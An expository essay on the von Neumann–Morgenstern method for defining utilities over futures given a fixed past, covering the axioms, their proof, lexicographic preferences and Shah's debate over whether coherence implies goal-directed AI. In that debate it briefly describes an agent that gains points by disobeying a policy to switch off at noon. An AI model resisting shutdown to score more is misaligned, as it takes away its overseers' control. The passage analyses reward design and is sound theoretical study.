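# Defining a utility function from preferences over futures, given a past: the von Neumann–Morgenstern method and its limits for agents

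## Worlds, pasts, futures and preferences that depend on them

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with what it believes and wants. The agent is usually a person but can be anything able to deliberate and act. A utility function, one of the field's main tools, assigns a number to each outcome the agent might end up with, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When it is unsure what an act will lead to, it prefers the act with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

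Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the dispute over where utility numbers come from to the early twentieth century, when Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that choices are the only secure foundation for claims about utility. If somebody picks tea over coffee, they rank tea higher, but the choice doesn't show that tea is twice as good for them or has a utility of exactly 5. In 1926 Frank Ramsey pointed out that choices under uncertainty provide more information than this. John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and, with Oskar Morgenstern, published a simpler version in 1944. Their theorem derives a utility function from an agent's preferences among gambles, provided those preferences meet a few conditions.

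What people want often depends on what has already happened to them, but the usual examples, holidays and prizes, leave out the agent's past. One way to account for it is to take a world as it stands at the moment of choice, ask how the agent ranks the futures that could follow, and apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern method to that ranking. The result is a utility function for that fixed past. But people can interpret "preferences given a world" in several ways, some of which lead to different utility functions.

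### Pasts, futures and lotteries

A past, w, is everything that has happened in a world up to the moment of choice. A future, f, is one complete way the world could continue from there. Together they make a whole history, (w, f). "Given a world" is shorthand for "given such a past". Each past has its own set of open futures, since some futures can't follow some pasts. For example, a future that starts with someone resuming work on a novel can't follow a past in which they never began it.

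Stuart Armstrong, who writes about how to infer human values, gives the example that boredom might make him want an orange if, and only if, he has been eating apples all week. To model this, let past A be a week of eating apples and past O a week of eating oranges. Three futures are possible after either week: the agent gets an apple, an orange or nothing. Each label stands for a complete future, and the three futures differ only in the fruit and its consequences. The agent prefers the orange to the apple after A, and the apple to the orange after O. It ranks getting nothing last in both cases.

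Some notation helps here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from weak preference: x ≽ y means that the agent finds x at least as desirable as y. Strict preference, x ≻ y, holds when x ≽ y but not y ≽ x. Indifference, x ∼ y, holds when the comparison goes both ways. With the past as a subscript, the agent's tastes are

- orange ≻_A apple ≻_A nothing
- apple ≻_O orange ≻_O nothing

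Each line compares futures that share a past, so we can't tell from either whether the agent would rather have had the week of apples or the week of oranges.

A lottery is a set of futures with a stated probability for each, for instance an even chance of an orange or nothing. A future that is certain counts as a lottery that gives it probability 1. The relation ≽_w ranks all the lotteries over the futures possible after w.

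Many economists treat a preference as a pattern in choices or in dispositions to choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take it to be a judgement that explains the choices. On either view, a record of what the agent did is not enough to establish a ranking for each past. The agent lives through only one of A and O in any one week, so at least one of the two lines above describes what it would judge or choose in a week it did not have.

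### What "given a world" can mean

Each fruit ranking compares continuations of a fixed past. The construction needs preferences "given a past" in this sense. The phrase can also describe an agent that revises its ranking after learning a fact, or one that ranks things now under a supposition.

Learning can change what an agent wants without changing its tastes. An agent that wants the apple on the table may cut it open, find it rotten and want the orange instead. It preferred sound fruit to rotten fruit all along and was wrong about the apple. Armstrong's *Conditional meta-preferences* is about preferences that depend on facts in roughly this way, especially preferences about one's own beliefs and values. For example, somebody might want to accept a philosophical position if they met a very convincing argument for it, or to give up a cause if pursuing it led to disaster. He adds that whether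 to call a preference "conditional" is often a matter of taste, since a person can say "I love chocolate", or "I love delicious things" and add that chocolate is delicious.

Armstrong treats tastes that vary with experience as a different type, and the fruit case shows why. The agent may learn nothing during its week of apples, since it knew on Monday what it would have eaten by Sunday, yet its taste still changes. The approach from the chocolate example partly works here, because the agent could always prefer whichever fruit it has eaten less of lately. But that is a fixed preference about whole histories, and no fixed ranking of apples and oranges alone would reproduce it.

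Supposition is harder to tell apart from learning. Richard Bradley's *Conditional desirability* (1999) treats a conditional attitude as part of the agent's current attitudes, the part that comes from considering the possibility that the condition is true, rather than as the attitude the agent would acquire on learning that it is true. Joyce's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999) likewise takes preference and probability under a supposition as basic notions, and quotes Brad Armendt's remark that "to hypothesize is not to acquire news". For example, an agent can suppose that a friend took the last apple and that the agent never finds out, and can have views about this (better that the friend enjoyed the apple than that it rotted). But the agent can't learn that both are true, because finding out about the apple would make the second false.

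Often the difference has no effect on the ranking. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, gives the reason, working in a theory due to Richard Jeffrey that ranks propositions. Let V(h) be the basic value that the agent puts on a whole history h, and let P be its probabilities. The desirability of a prospect X, once the agent has either learned or supposed a condition C, is

Σ_h V(h) · P(h | X and C).

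The formula averages the basic values of the histories in which X and C are both true, weighting each by its probability. The calculation is the same whether the agent believes C or only supposes it. The result depends on V staying fixed, an assumption Schwarz states explicitly. Boredom need not violate this assumption, since V can already rank (A, orange) above (A, apple), but an experience that changes the agent's basic values would.

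Bradley's own measure of X given C is the desirability of X and C together minus the desirability of C. If X and C are independent goods worth $5 each, X given C comes out at 5 on his measure and at 10 on the formula above. Schwarz thinks the two measures don't really disagree, and he seems right about rankings under a single condition. Bradley subtracts the same amount from every prospect considered under C, which moves the zero point but keeps the prospects in the same order.

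Joyce also distinguishes two ways to suppose something. An agent can ask what else is likely if it did in fact eat oranges all week (perhaps the shop had run out of apples), or what would have followed if it had eaten them. Evidential decision theorists evaluate acts by the first kind of supposition and causal decision theorists by the second. The distinction mostly doesn't matter for preferences given a past. A past, as used here, is complete, so it already includes whether the shop had apples, and the probabilities in each lottery are given.

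### The ranking now and the ranking then

We can ask an agent how it now ranks the futures that follow a past w it has not lived through, and how it would rank them if it stood at the end of w. The two rankings may well be the same. On Monday, the fruit-eater can foresee that a week of apples will bore it, want its later tastes to be satisfied, and so already rank the orange first for the Sunday after that week. It might instead wrongly expect to go on wanting apples. The rankings would then differ, but only because of that mistake, and a better forecast would make them agree.

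A drug that creates a craving for more of itself can make a person's preferences diverge without any of them being mistaken. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines that someone injects you with such a drug, and you wake every morning from then on with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the injection is in itself pleasant or painful. The desire would become very painful if you went without for an hour, but you will always have ample supplies. Parfit expects that you would still prefer not to become an addict and would always regret having become one, even though both feelings might be far weaker than each morning's desire. He was arguing against the view that a life goes better the more desire-fulfilment it contains in total. That view implies that the injection makes your life better, which he found implausible.

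Parfit's example is about whether to become addicted, so its options have different pasts. It needs some changes before it gives two rankings of the same futures. Suppose that in past D the agent has already had the first injection, and that going without is painless, however long it lasts. After D, the agent can either take a dose every morning or take no more doses and have a craving that stays unmet. Someone who has never taken the drug may well rank going without first for a life that contains D, knowing that the craving would be there. At the end of D, the same person ranks the daily dose first. Both answers rank the same futures given the same past, and neither rests on ignorance, so more information will not reconcile them.

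One could object that the addict does not really prefer the dose, since Parfit's addict wants to be cured. Parfit separates "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole, from local desires such as this morning's, and he thinks theories of what is good for a person should use the global ones. If the addict's overall ranking is its global preference, then it too ranks going without first, despite a strong urge for the drug, and the conflict disappears. The example therefore needs an addict whose craving has changed its overall ranking, so that it still wants the drug on reflection. Parfit did not describe such an addict, but one is plausible.

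We write ≽_w for the ranking the agent has at the end of w. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method would work just as well on the ranking the agent has beforehand, provided that ranking meets the same conditions. In the drug case, the two utility functions would rank the futures in opposite orders. Anyone who defines utility from "the agent's preferences given w" therefore has to say when the agent holds them.

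### From a ranking to numbers

An ordinal utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers to options the agent is indifferent between. After the week of apples, we could assign 3 to the orange, 2 to the apple and 0 to getting nothing, or we could assign 10, 2 and 0. Both are ordinal utility functions for ≽_A restricted to the three sure futures, and neither is more correct than the other. With finitely many options, such a function exists whenever the agent can compare every pair and its comparisons are transitive.

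Suppose the agent can choose between a certain apple and a coin toss that brings an orange on heads and nothing on tails. With the first set of numbers, the toss has an expected utility of 1.5, which is less than the apple's 2. With the second set, its expected utility is 5, which is more than the apple's. The agent should therefore choose the apple in the first case and the toss in the second, even though the order of the three futures is the same in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses other numbers to show that expected values of merely ordinal utilities have no meaning, because a permissible relabelling can reverse the comparison.

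The coin toss requires a cardinal measure, which captures how far apart the options are as well as their order. An apple after a week of apples might be nearly as good as an orange or barely better than nothing, and the ranking would be the same. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this kind of measure to a thermometer scale. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so "twice as hot" has no definite meaning. But the step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 36 and 18 degrees. The zero and the unit are conventions that don't affect the relative sizes of the gaps. With lengths, ratios don't depend on the unit either, so an arm four times as long as a pencil in centimeters is also four times as long in inches. Utilities don't need meaningful ratios, because two utility functions that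 differ only in their zero and unit always rank lotteries the same way by expected utility.

The agent's answer to the coin toss is also a preference, and it gives us information that the order of the three fruit futures doesn't. If the agent goes by expected utility and takes the toss, then its utility for the apple is less than halfway from its utility for nothing to its utility for the orange. Its choices about lotteries with other odds would narrow down the apple's utility further. When does an agent's ranking of lotteries, given a past, determine a number for each future, up to the choice of zero and unit?

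## How the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give a utility function for one past

If an agent's ranking of lotteries, given a past, meets four conditions called the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the ranking determines a number for each future. The axioms apply to one ranking, ≽_w, at a time, so they don't limit how the agent's rankings after different pasts relate to each other.

The axioms use mixtures of lotteries. If L and N are lotteries over the futures open after w, and p is a probability, the mixture pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise. It counts as a single lottery over those futures. For example, if L is an even chance of an orange or nothing and N is a sure apple, then 0.2L + 0.8N gives the agent an apple with probability 0.8, an orange with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.1.

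### The four axioms

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, state the axioms for outcomes of any kind. For the futures open after w, and for any lotteries L, M and N over them, the axioms are:

- Completeness: L ≽_w M or M ≽_w L. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if L ≽_w M and M ≽_w N, then L ≽_w N.
- Continuity: if L ≽_w M and M ≽_w N, then there is a probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ∼_w M. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.
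- Independence: for every p above 0, L ≽_w M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽_w pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their order.

Completeness requires the agent to compare a great many lotteries. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, includes every lottery with finitely many possible results, partly because the mathematics is easier when any mixture of two lotteries is also in the ranking. He notes that some of these lotteries may not correspond to anything the agent could do. An agent with no view about some pairs of lotteries fails the axiom, even if it never has to choose between them.

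Fishburn has a good example against the transitivity of indifference. You would surely rather have $36 than $35. But you might be indifferent between $35 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, and also between that toss and $36. If indifference were transitive, you would have to be indifferent between $35 and $36. The axioms describe an agent who can value the toss to the dollar, which most people can't do.

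Fishburn reports that many regard independence as the core of the theory. The usual defence treats a mixture as a gamble in two stages. You pick L or M, then flip a coin that lands heads with probability p. On heads you get the lottery you picked, and on tails you get N. Your pick matters only on heads, so you should pick the lottery you like better.

Fishburn also shows how the axiom can help someone who is unsure what they prefer. Consider two lotteries over sums of money:

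- R gives $50 with probability 0.10, $80 with probability 0.45 and $100 with probability 0.45.
- S gives $0 with probability 0.02, $80 with probability 0.45 and $100 with probability 0.53.

It is hard to have a firm preference between R and S. But R is a 0.1 chance of a sure $50 and a 0.9 chance of a coin toss between $80 and $100. S is a 0.1 chance of a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and a 0.9 chance of the same coin toss. Someone who definitely prefers the gamble to the sure $50 should therefore prefer S to R. People don't always choose this way, and the economist Maurice Allais used a pair of choices to argue against the independence axiom.

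*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth axiom, which requires indifference between any two gambles that lead to the same results with the same probabilities, however many stages each has. We don't need it here because the definition of a mixture already treats such gambles as one lottery. Treating them as one lottery is still an assumption about the agent because, as Fishburn remarks, someone might find a gamble with two stages more exciting than an equivalent gamble with one.

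### The theorem and its proof

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to expected utility. The ranking ≽_w satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u_w on the futures open after w such that, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽_w M exactly when Σ_f L(f) · u_w(f) ≥ Σ_f M(f) · u_w(f).

Here L(f) is the probability of the future f under L, so each sum is an expected utility. The function u_w is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that the functions that represent the ranking in this way are exactly those of the form a·u_w + b with a > 0.

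The proof also shows how to find the utilities. Suppose that only finitely many futures are open after w. By completeness and transitivity, at least one of them is best and at least one is worst, and any ties can be broken arbitrarily. If the agent is indifferent between the best and the worst, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant function represents its preferences. Otherwise, we give the best future utility 1 and the worst utility 0. After the week of apples, the future with the orange has utility 1 and the future with nothing has utility 0.

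Next, independence implies that a larger chance of the best future is always better. Suppose an agent can have either a 0.5 chance or a 0.4 chance of an orange, and otherwise gets nothing. The agent prefers an orange to nothing, so by independence it prefers the 0.5 chance to nothing. The 0.4 chance is equivalent to a gamble that gives the 0.5 chance with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If we replace the "nothing" in this gamble with another copy of the 0.5 chance, the agent gets the 0.5 chance whatever happens. Because the agent prefers the 0.5 chance to the "nothing" it replaced, independence implies that it prefers the 0.5 chance to the 0.4 chance. The same argument works for any two probabilities.

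Continuity then lets us assign a number to each future in between. For the apple, it guarantees that the agent is indifferent between a sure apple and some chance of an orange. If that chance is 0.4, we set u_A(apple) = 0.4. The agent can't also be indifferent at 0.45, because transitivity would then make it indifferent between a 0.4 and a 0.45 chance of an orange, but it prefers the larger chance. So the apple can have only one number.

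Fishburn uses a weaker version of continuity, which requires only that when an agent strictly prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and some mixture is worse. This is enough to find a point of indifference. As the chance of an orange rises from 0 to 1, the gamble goes from worse than the apple to better than it, and it crosses only once because larger chances are better. Suppose the crossing comes at 0.4. If the 0.4 chance were better than the apple, we could mix in a small chance of nothing and the gamble would still be better, so the crossing would have come earlier. If the 0.4 chance were worse than the apple, we could mix in a small chance of an orange and the gamble would still be worse, so the crossing would come later. The agent must therefore be indifferent at 0.4. The argument uses only mixtures, so it doesn't need to define when two lotteries are close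 to each other. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Herstein and Milnor wrote their 1953 version of the theorem to avoid needing that definition.

The remaining step extends the numbers from futures to lotteries. It relies on a consequence of independence: we can swap any future in a lottery for a gamble that the agent finds equally good, and the agent will be indifferent to the change. Take a lottery that gives an apple with probability 0.5, an orange with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.2. An apple is as good as a 0.4 chance of an orange, so we put that gamble in the apple's place. The 0.5 chance of an apple becomes a 0.2 chance of an orange and a 0.3 chance of nothing. Altogether, the agent now has a 0.5 chance of an orange and a 0.5 chance of nothing. The expected utility of the original lottery is the same number:

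0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5.

In any lottery L, we can replace each future f with a gamble that gives the best future with probability u_w(f) and the worst otherwise. The total chance of the best future is then Σ_f L(f) · u_w(f), which is the expected utility of L. So the agent is indifferent between L and a single gamble that gives the best future with that probability and the worst otherwise. By transitivity, the agent ranks any two lotteries as it ranks their matching gambles. It prefers the gamble with the larger chance of the best future, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

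It is easier to prove the converse, that an agent who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies the axioms. The ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. It satisfies independence because the expected utility of pL + (1 − p)N is p times that of L plus (1 − p) times that of N, so the N terms cancel when we compare this mixture with pM + (1 − p)N. For continuity, if L is better than N and M lies between them, we can solve for the p that gives pL + (1 − p)N the same expected utility as M.

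Uniqueness takes one line of algebra. Let v be any other function whose expected value reproduces the ranking. The agent is indifferent between f and a gamble that gives the best future with probability u_w(f), so v must satisfy

v(f) = u_w(f) · v(best) + (1 − u_w(f)) · v(worst) = [v(best) − v(worst)] · u_w(f) + v(worst).

This is a·u_w(f) + b, where a is the gap between v(best) and v(worst) and b is v(worst).

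With infinitely many futures, there may be no best or worst one. Fishburn's proof covers this case if each lottery has finitely many possible results. He picks two lotteries, one better than the other, and finds utilities for every lottery ranked between them in the way just described. He then does the same for wider intervals, rescales the utilities so that they agree on the original two lotteries, and shows that they agree wherever else the intervals overlap.

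Even with finitely many futures, the reference points needn't be the best and the worst. We could give the apple utility 1 and nothing utility 0. Since the apple is as good as a 0.4 chance of an orange, 0.4 times the orange's utility must equal 1, so the orange's utility is 2.5. These utilities are the earlier ones multiplied by 2.5.

### What the numbers mean

After the week of apples, the orange has a utility of 1, the apple 0.4 and nothing 0. The coin toss between an orange and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent prefers it to a sure apple. Suppose that after the week of oranges the agent is indifferent between a sure orange and a 0.7 chance of an apple. Then u_O gives the apple 1, the orange 0.7 and nothing 0. An even chance of an apple has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent now prefers a sure orange.

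As with temperatures, only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. The gap between the apple and the orange is 0.6 and the gap between nothing and the apple is 0.4, so going from an apple to an orange is worth 1.5 times as much as going from nothing to an apple. But u_A doesn't imply that an apple is 40% as good as an orange.

That ratio describes the risks the agent will take. If the agent swaps a sure apple for a gamble, it may move up to an orange or drop to nothing. The step up counts for 1.5 times as much as the step down, so the agent is indifferent between the apple and the gamble when the drop is 1.5 times as likely as the gain, with a 0.6 chance of nothing and a 0.4 chance of an orange.

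Squaring the numbers in u_A would keep the three sure futures in order but put some lotteries in the wrong order. Fishburn points out that we could instead square the expected utility of every lottery and keep all the lotteries in order. But we could no longer calculate a lottery's number by averaging the numbers of its possible results.

The LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory* stresses that these utilities describe an agent's decisions, including its attitude to risk, rather than its well-being. If someone won't stake $100 on a 10% chance of $1,000, we can infer only that their utility for $100 is higher than the gamble's expected utility. Similarly, two agents that have just had a week of apples can get exactly the same pleasure from each fruit and still have different utilities for the apple. If one gives up a sure apple for any chance of an orange above 0.4, and the other is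 more cautious and requires a chance above 0.6, their utilities for the apple are 0.4 and 0.6. The post follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in suggesting a separate quantity for how well off someone is.

In an ordinary decision problem, we start from utilities and work out which option is best. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, von Neumann's method applies the same principle in reverse, working out the agent's utilities from its preferences. The coin toss has a utility of 0.5 because of how the agent ranks it against other lotteries, so that number doesn't explain why the agent takes the toss.

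We also can't compare numbers from two different scales. The orange after a week of apples and the apple after a week of oranges both have a utility of 1 only because we assigned 1 to the best future on each scale. We could multiply u_O by 100 and it would still represent ≽_O. So the figures 0.7 and 0.4 are no evidence that an orange after the week of oranges is better than an apple after the week of apples.

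Comparisons between people face the same problem. The LessWrong post suggests that a group that decides by adding its members' utilities could first rescale each member's utilities to the same mean and variance. This would make the sums well defined, but the post describes it as a way to share power over the group's decisions, not welfare. The common scale comes from the group's rule, because the members' rankings alone don't determine one.

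### When continuity fails

Fishburn tests continuity with a newly minted penny. You can take $1 for certain or have the penny flipped n times. If every flip comes up heads, you are executed, and otherwise you get $2. Someone who would take the $1 for every n violates continuity. With 100 flips, only one of the 2^100 possible sequences (a 31-digit number) leads to execution. Fishburn expects that many people would accept the gamble for a large enough n. He adds that defenders of the axiom often point to people's willingness to cross the street or drive a car. This is decent evidence that most people satisfy continuity, but it doesn't show that refusing the gamble would be irrational, and according to the LessWrong post it wouldn't be.

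To add a refusal of this kind to the fruit example, suppose that a fourth future, in which the agent dies, is also possible after the week of apples. The agent always prefers the lottery with the lower chance of death, and uses u_A to compare the fruit only when the chances of death are equal. This kind of ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter, and by the second only when the first letters match.

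This agent prefers a sure apple to any gamble between an orange and a chance of death, even a one-in-a-billion chance. With no chance of death, it prefers the orange. So there is no probability at which it is indifferent between the apple and the gamble. It still satisfies the other three axioms, but no single utility function can represent its preferences. If the orange has a utility of 1 and death has 0, the apple's utility must be above every number less than 1, so it must be at least 1. But it must also be below 1, because the agent prefers the orange to the apple.

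Melvin Hausner worked out what happens without continuity in a 1952 study for the RAND Corporation. In place of a single number, each future gets an ordered list of numbers. With a list of two, there are two utility functions, u_1 and u_2, and the agent prefers L to M when

- L has the higher expected value of u_1, or
- L and M have the same expected value of u_1, and L has the higher expected value of u_2.

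For the agent that fears death, u_1 is 0 for death and 1 for everything else, while u_2 matches u_A on the three fruit futures and can be 0 for death. A sure apple has expected values (1, 0.4). A 0.999 chance of an orange with a 0.001 chance of death has (0.999, 0.999), so the agent prefers the apple because its first number is higher, without comparing the second. An even chance of an orange or nothing has (1, 0.5), so the agent prefers it to the apple because the first numbers tie and its second is higher.

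According to Fishburn, Hausner's axioms do not guarantee that the list is finite. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives such lists more directly and also covers the finite case.

The function at the top of the list, u_1, is unique up to a positive affine transformation, just like an ordinary utility function. We have more freedom in choosing u_2, because we can also add any multiple of u_1 to it without changing the ranking. The agent only consults u_2 when two options have the same expected value of u_1, so the addition changes their expected values of u_2 by the same amount. This is why death could have any number in u_2.

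*VNM expected utility theory* argues that the difference between Hausner's theory and the ordinary one rarely matters in practice. An agent consults u_2 only if it can't find any difference in u_1 between its options, and while it has time, it would do better to keep looking for one. The post's best example of a tie is someone bidding on one of two pairs of socks in online auctions that close at the same moment, with no time to work out which colour gives them a better chance of immortality. In nearly every other case, we could drop u_2 and treat the agent as an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

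That may be right, but dropping u_2 also drops the tastes we began with, since u_1 in the fruit example gives the orange, the apple and nothing the same utility. An agent that ranked lotteries lexicographically would hardly ever act on those tastes, because one fruit would nearly always be slightly more likely to choke it. Someone who just reaches for the orange is probably not ranking futures lexicographically.

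The same agent does satisfy continuity if we leave out death and consider only lotteries over the three fruit futures, and u_A then represents its ranking. So whether a past yields a single utility function can depend on which futures the ranking covers.

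## What counts as a future, and whether the axioms then rule anything out

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem works for any set of outcomes. The axioms don't specify what an outcome is or how much detail its description contains, so whoever applies the theorem has to choose. So far, the outcomes have been complete futures after a fixed past. An outcome could also be an end state, meaning how things stand once everything is over, or a whole history, which includes both the past and the future.

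What we count as a future limits what an agent's utility function can depend on. If a future is a snapshot that records only which fruit the bored fruit-eater has on Sunday, no function on snapshots fits its tastes, because they depend on the week before. If we fix the past, we can use u_A after week A and u_O after week O. If we use whole histories, a single function can give (A, orange) and (O, orange) different numbers.

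Futures after a fixed past are much closer to whole histories than to end states, because a complete future contains everything that happens after w, in order, and not only the final state. If whole histories are so detailed that the axioms rule nothing out, the same is true of complete futures.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that the axioms do lose their grip. He was answering a line of thought about advanced AI. A very intelligent system would avoid mistakes that others could exploit, so it would look like an expected utility maximiser, so it would pursue goals, and the results could be catastrophic if its goals were even slightly wrong. Shah objects to the step from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals. His argument goes roughly like this:

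1. An agent's policy gives the action it takes after every possible history so far.
2. The outcomes are whole histories, including the agent's own actions.
3. For any policy, there is a utility function on whole histories that the policy maximises.
4. Some policies are not goal-directed.
5. So an agent can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed.

The third step has a short proof. We can give a whole history utility 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 for certain, even in a random world, because chance affects what happens to the agent, not whether it follows the policy. An agent that might depart from the policy has a chance of getting 0, so its expected utility is below 1. An agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of any function satisfies all four axioms, so the axioms can't exclude this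 function.

Shah scores each action separately, giving the agent 1 for every step at which it follows the policy. A commenter pointed out that the agent could score more by disobeying. If the policy is to switch off at noon, the agent could disobey once, stay on and collect points all afternoon. Giving it 0 at every step after its first departure from the policy fixes this, as does scoring the history as a whole.

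For the fourth step, Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent with randomly generated actions. He leaves the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition, but on any ordinary reading, a robot that twitches whatever happens isn't trying to bring anything about. It could even be intelligent, since some part of it might predict the future very accurately without affecting its movements.

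*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) reduces Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Its author thinks Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals, but accepts that the argument is technically sound.

The construction also works for a single past w. We can give utility 1 to the futures in which the agent follows its policy after w, and 0 to the rest. So u_w exists even for an agent that twitches forever after w. If we know only that an agent has a utility function on complete futures, we can't predict anything it will do.

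### Paying to travel in a circle

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* borrows an example from Steve Omohundro. An agent prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Omohundro said it will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Starting in San Francisco, it pays for a taxi to Berkeley, another to San Jose, and a third back to San Francisco, where the cycle can repeat.

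If the outcomes are cities, the agent's preferences violate the transitivity axiom, and no utility function fits them. Such a function would need u(Berkeley) > u(San Francisco), u(San Jose) > u(Berkeley) and u(San Francisco) > u(San Jose), which together would make u(San Francisco) greater than itself.

If the outcomes are whole histories, it's easy to find a utility function that makes the circuit the best choice. Suppose the agent takes one ride a day and each ride costs $10. The function gives a history one point for every day the agent spends in the city that the circuit would have reached by then (Berkeley on day 1, San Jose on day 2, San Francisco on day 3, and so on), and subtracts 0.1 for each fare. Going round the circuit earns 0.9 a day. Staying in San Francisco saves the fares but earns a point only every third day. Other itineraries are also worse than the circuit, because each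 day off schedule loses a point and saves at most a fare or two.

People do travel in circles for good reasons, so this function is less contrived than it looks. *consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that going back and forth makes sense for someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, similarly notes that someone who flies to Paris and back has paid an airline to end up where they started, and doesn't feel cheated.

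So we can't tell from the taxi receipts alone whether an agent is confused or a commuter. We could learn more by offering it a choice in San Francisco between staying for three days with its $30 and spending the money on three days of travel that end back in San Francisco. An agent that cares only about its money and the city it ends up in should stay, because it ends up in San Francisco either way, while the commuter should go. If the agent prefers to stay but still pays for every ride when we offer the rides one at a time, we have good evidence that its preferences are cyclic.

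Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, thinks that examples like the twitching robot are persuasive because they conflate two questions. The first is whether a system has preferences at all, and how we can tell what they are. The second is whether any given set of preferences is trivially representable by a utility function. Carlsmith finds the first question hard and doesn't try to answer it, but the answer to the second is plainly no. If you prefer puppies to flowers, flowers to mud and mud to puppies, no utility function can represent your preferences.

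Carlsmith's version of the robot is a twitching madman. Suppose God takes the man outside the world and offers him two buttons. One creates a world in which he twitches exactly as he does now, and the other creates a world in which he is sane and healthy. If he valued those twitches above everything, he would press the button for twitching every time. Carlsmith expects that he would instead twitch until he hit a button at random. The utility function that assigns 1 to his actual behaviour fits his movements, but it doesn't represent his preferences.

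When outcomes are complete futures, the axioms still exclude many rankings. An agent that ranks three complete futures in a circle violates transitivity, and an agent that avoids any extra risk of death, however small, violates continuity. But the axioms don't seem to exclude any behaviour, because behaviour reveals so little of the ranking. A policy covers only the choices that can come up in the agent's world, and most of the lotteries over complete futures that ≽_w ranks will never be offered. Shah makes the related point that most of the axioms are about lotteries, and that if we only see an agent getting one history rather than another, we can always rank the one it got higher. In the discussion of his post, he also agreed that maximising expected utility isn't an empty requirement if we know how a system would behave in counterfactual choices.

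### Whether to leave out the journey

Some readers of Shah's post objected that nobody had meant utility functions over arbitrary histories. Arbital's examples are about which city you are in or which pizza topping you get. If those are the outcomes, an agent that pays to go round in a circle wastes time and money, whatever its goals.

Shah replied that he knew this was the intended claim. But the theorem applies to histories as well as to states, so anyone who wants the stronger conclusion must also assume that the agent's utility depends only on states. That assumption may be intuitive, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. In the post he adds that a function on snapshots can't capture everything we're interested in. For example, most people care whether they kept their promises, not only how things turn out.

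He also doubted that "states" would be restrictive enough. A full snapshot of the world after the taxi rides includes the receipts, the drivers' memories and the extra wear on the tyres, so it differs from the snapshot after three days at home. A utility function on full snapshots could therefore reward the circuit almost as easily as one on histories. To rule out the circuit, we have to assume that the agent cares only about a few coarse features, such as where it is and how much money it has.

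People who defend the intended claim usually support this assumption with facts about where agents come from. Eliezer Yudkowsky has replied that nearly any process that trains an AI system grades it on later results, and strategies that run in circles do badly. Evolution does much the same to organisms. Shah had already agreed that no one would build an agent that only twitches, but he argued that this is an empirical fact about the people who build agents, and the theorem doesn't contain it. He also expects that an agent that maximises an explicitly stored utility function will usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down.

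Grace makes a different objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021). An observer can always find a utility function that fits what a creature has done, but the creature's own preferences may still conflict with each other. If they do, the creature has a reason to change them. This seems right, and it doesn't contradict Shah, but it assumes that the creature has preferences, and the twitching robot has none.

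### Maurice and the mountains

The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), discusses a traveller called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if he has to choose between mountaineering and staying home, he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home. His preferences run in a circle:

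home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

Maurice can reply that "home" stands for two different outcomes. Write H_R for staying home when he could have gone to Rome, and H_M for staying home when he could have gone mountaineering. Only H_M is cowardly. His preferences are then

H_R ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H_M,

and the cycle has disappeared. The new description writes a piece of Maurice's past, the offer he turned down, into the outcome. If the outcomes are whole histories, the offer is already there. If they are futures after a past that ends before anyone makes him an offer, it is there too.

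Broome worries that anyone can use this defence. If we describe each outcome as "x, having refused y", each outcome can come up in only one pair, the choice between x and y. A cycle needs an outcome that the agent chooses in one pair and rejects in another, so the agent's choices can't form a cycle, whatever they are. Transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer H_R to mountaineering, but he can never face that choice, because H_R is staying home when the alternative was Rome. If the alternative is mountaineering, staying home is H_M. So transitivity no longer limits what he can choose.

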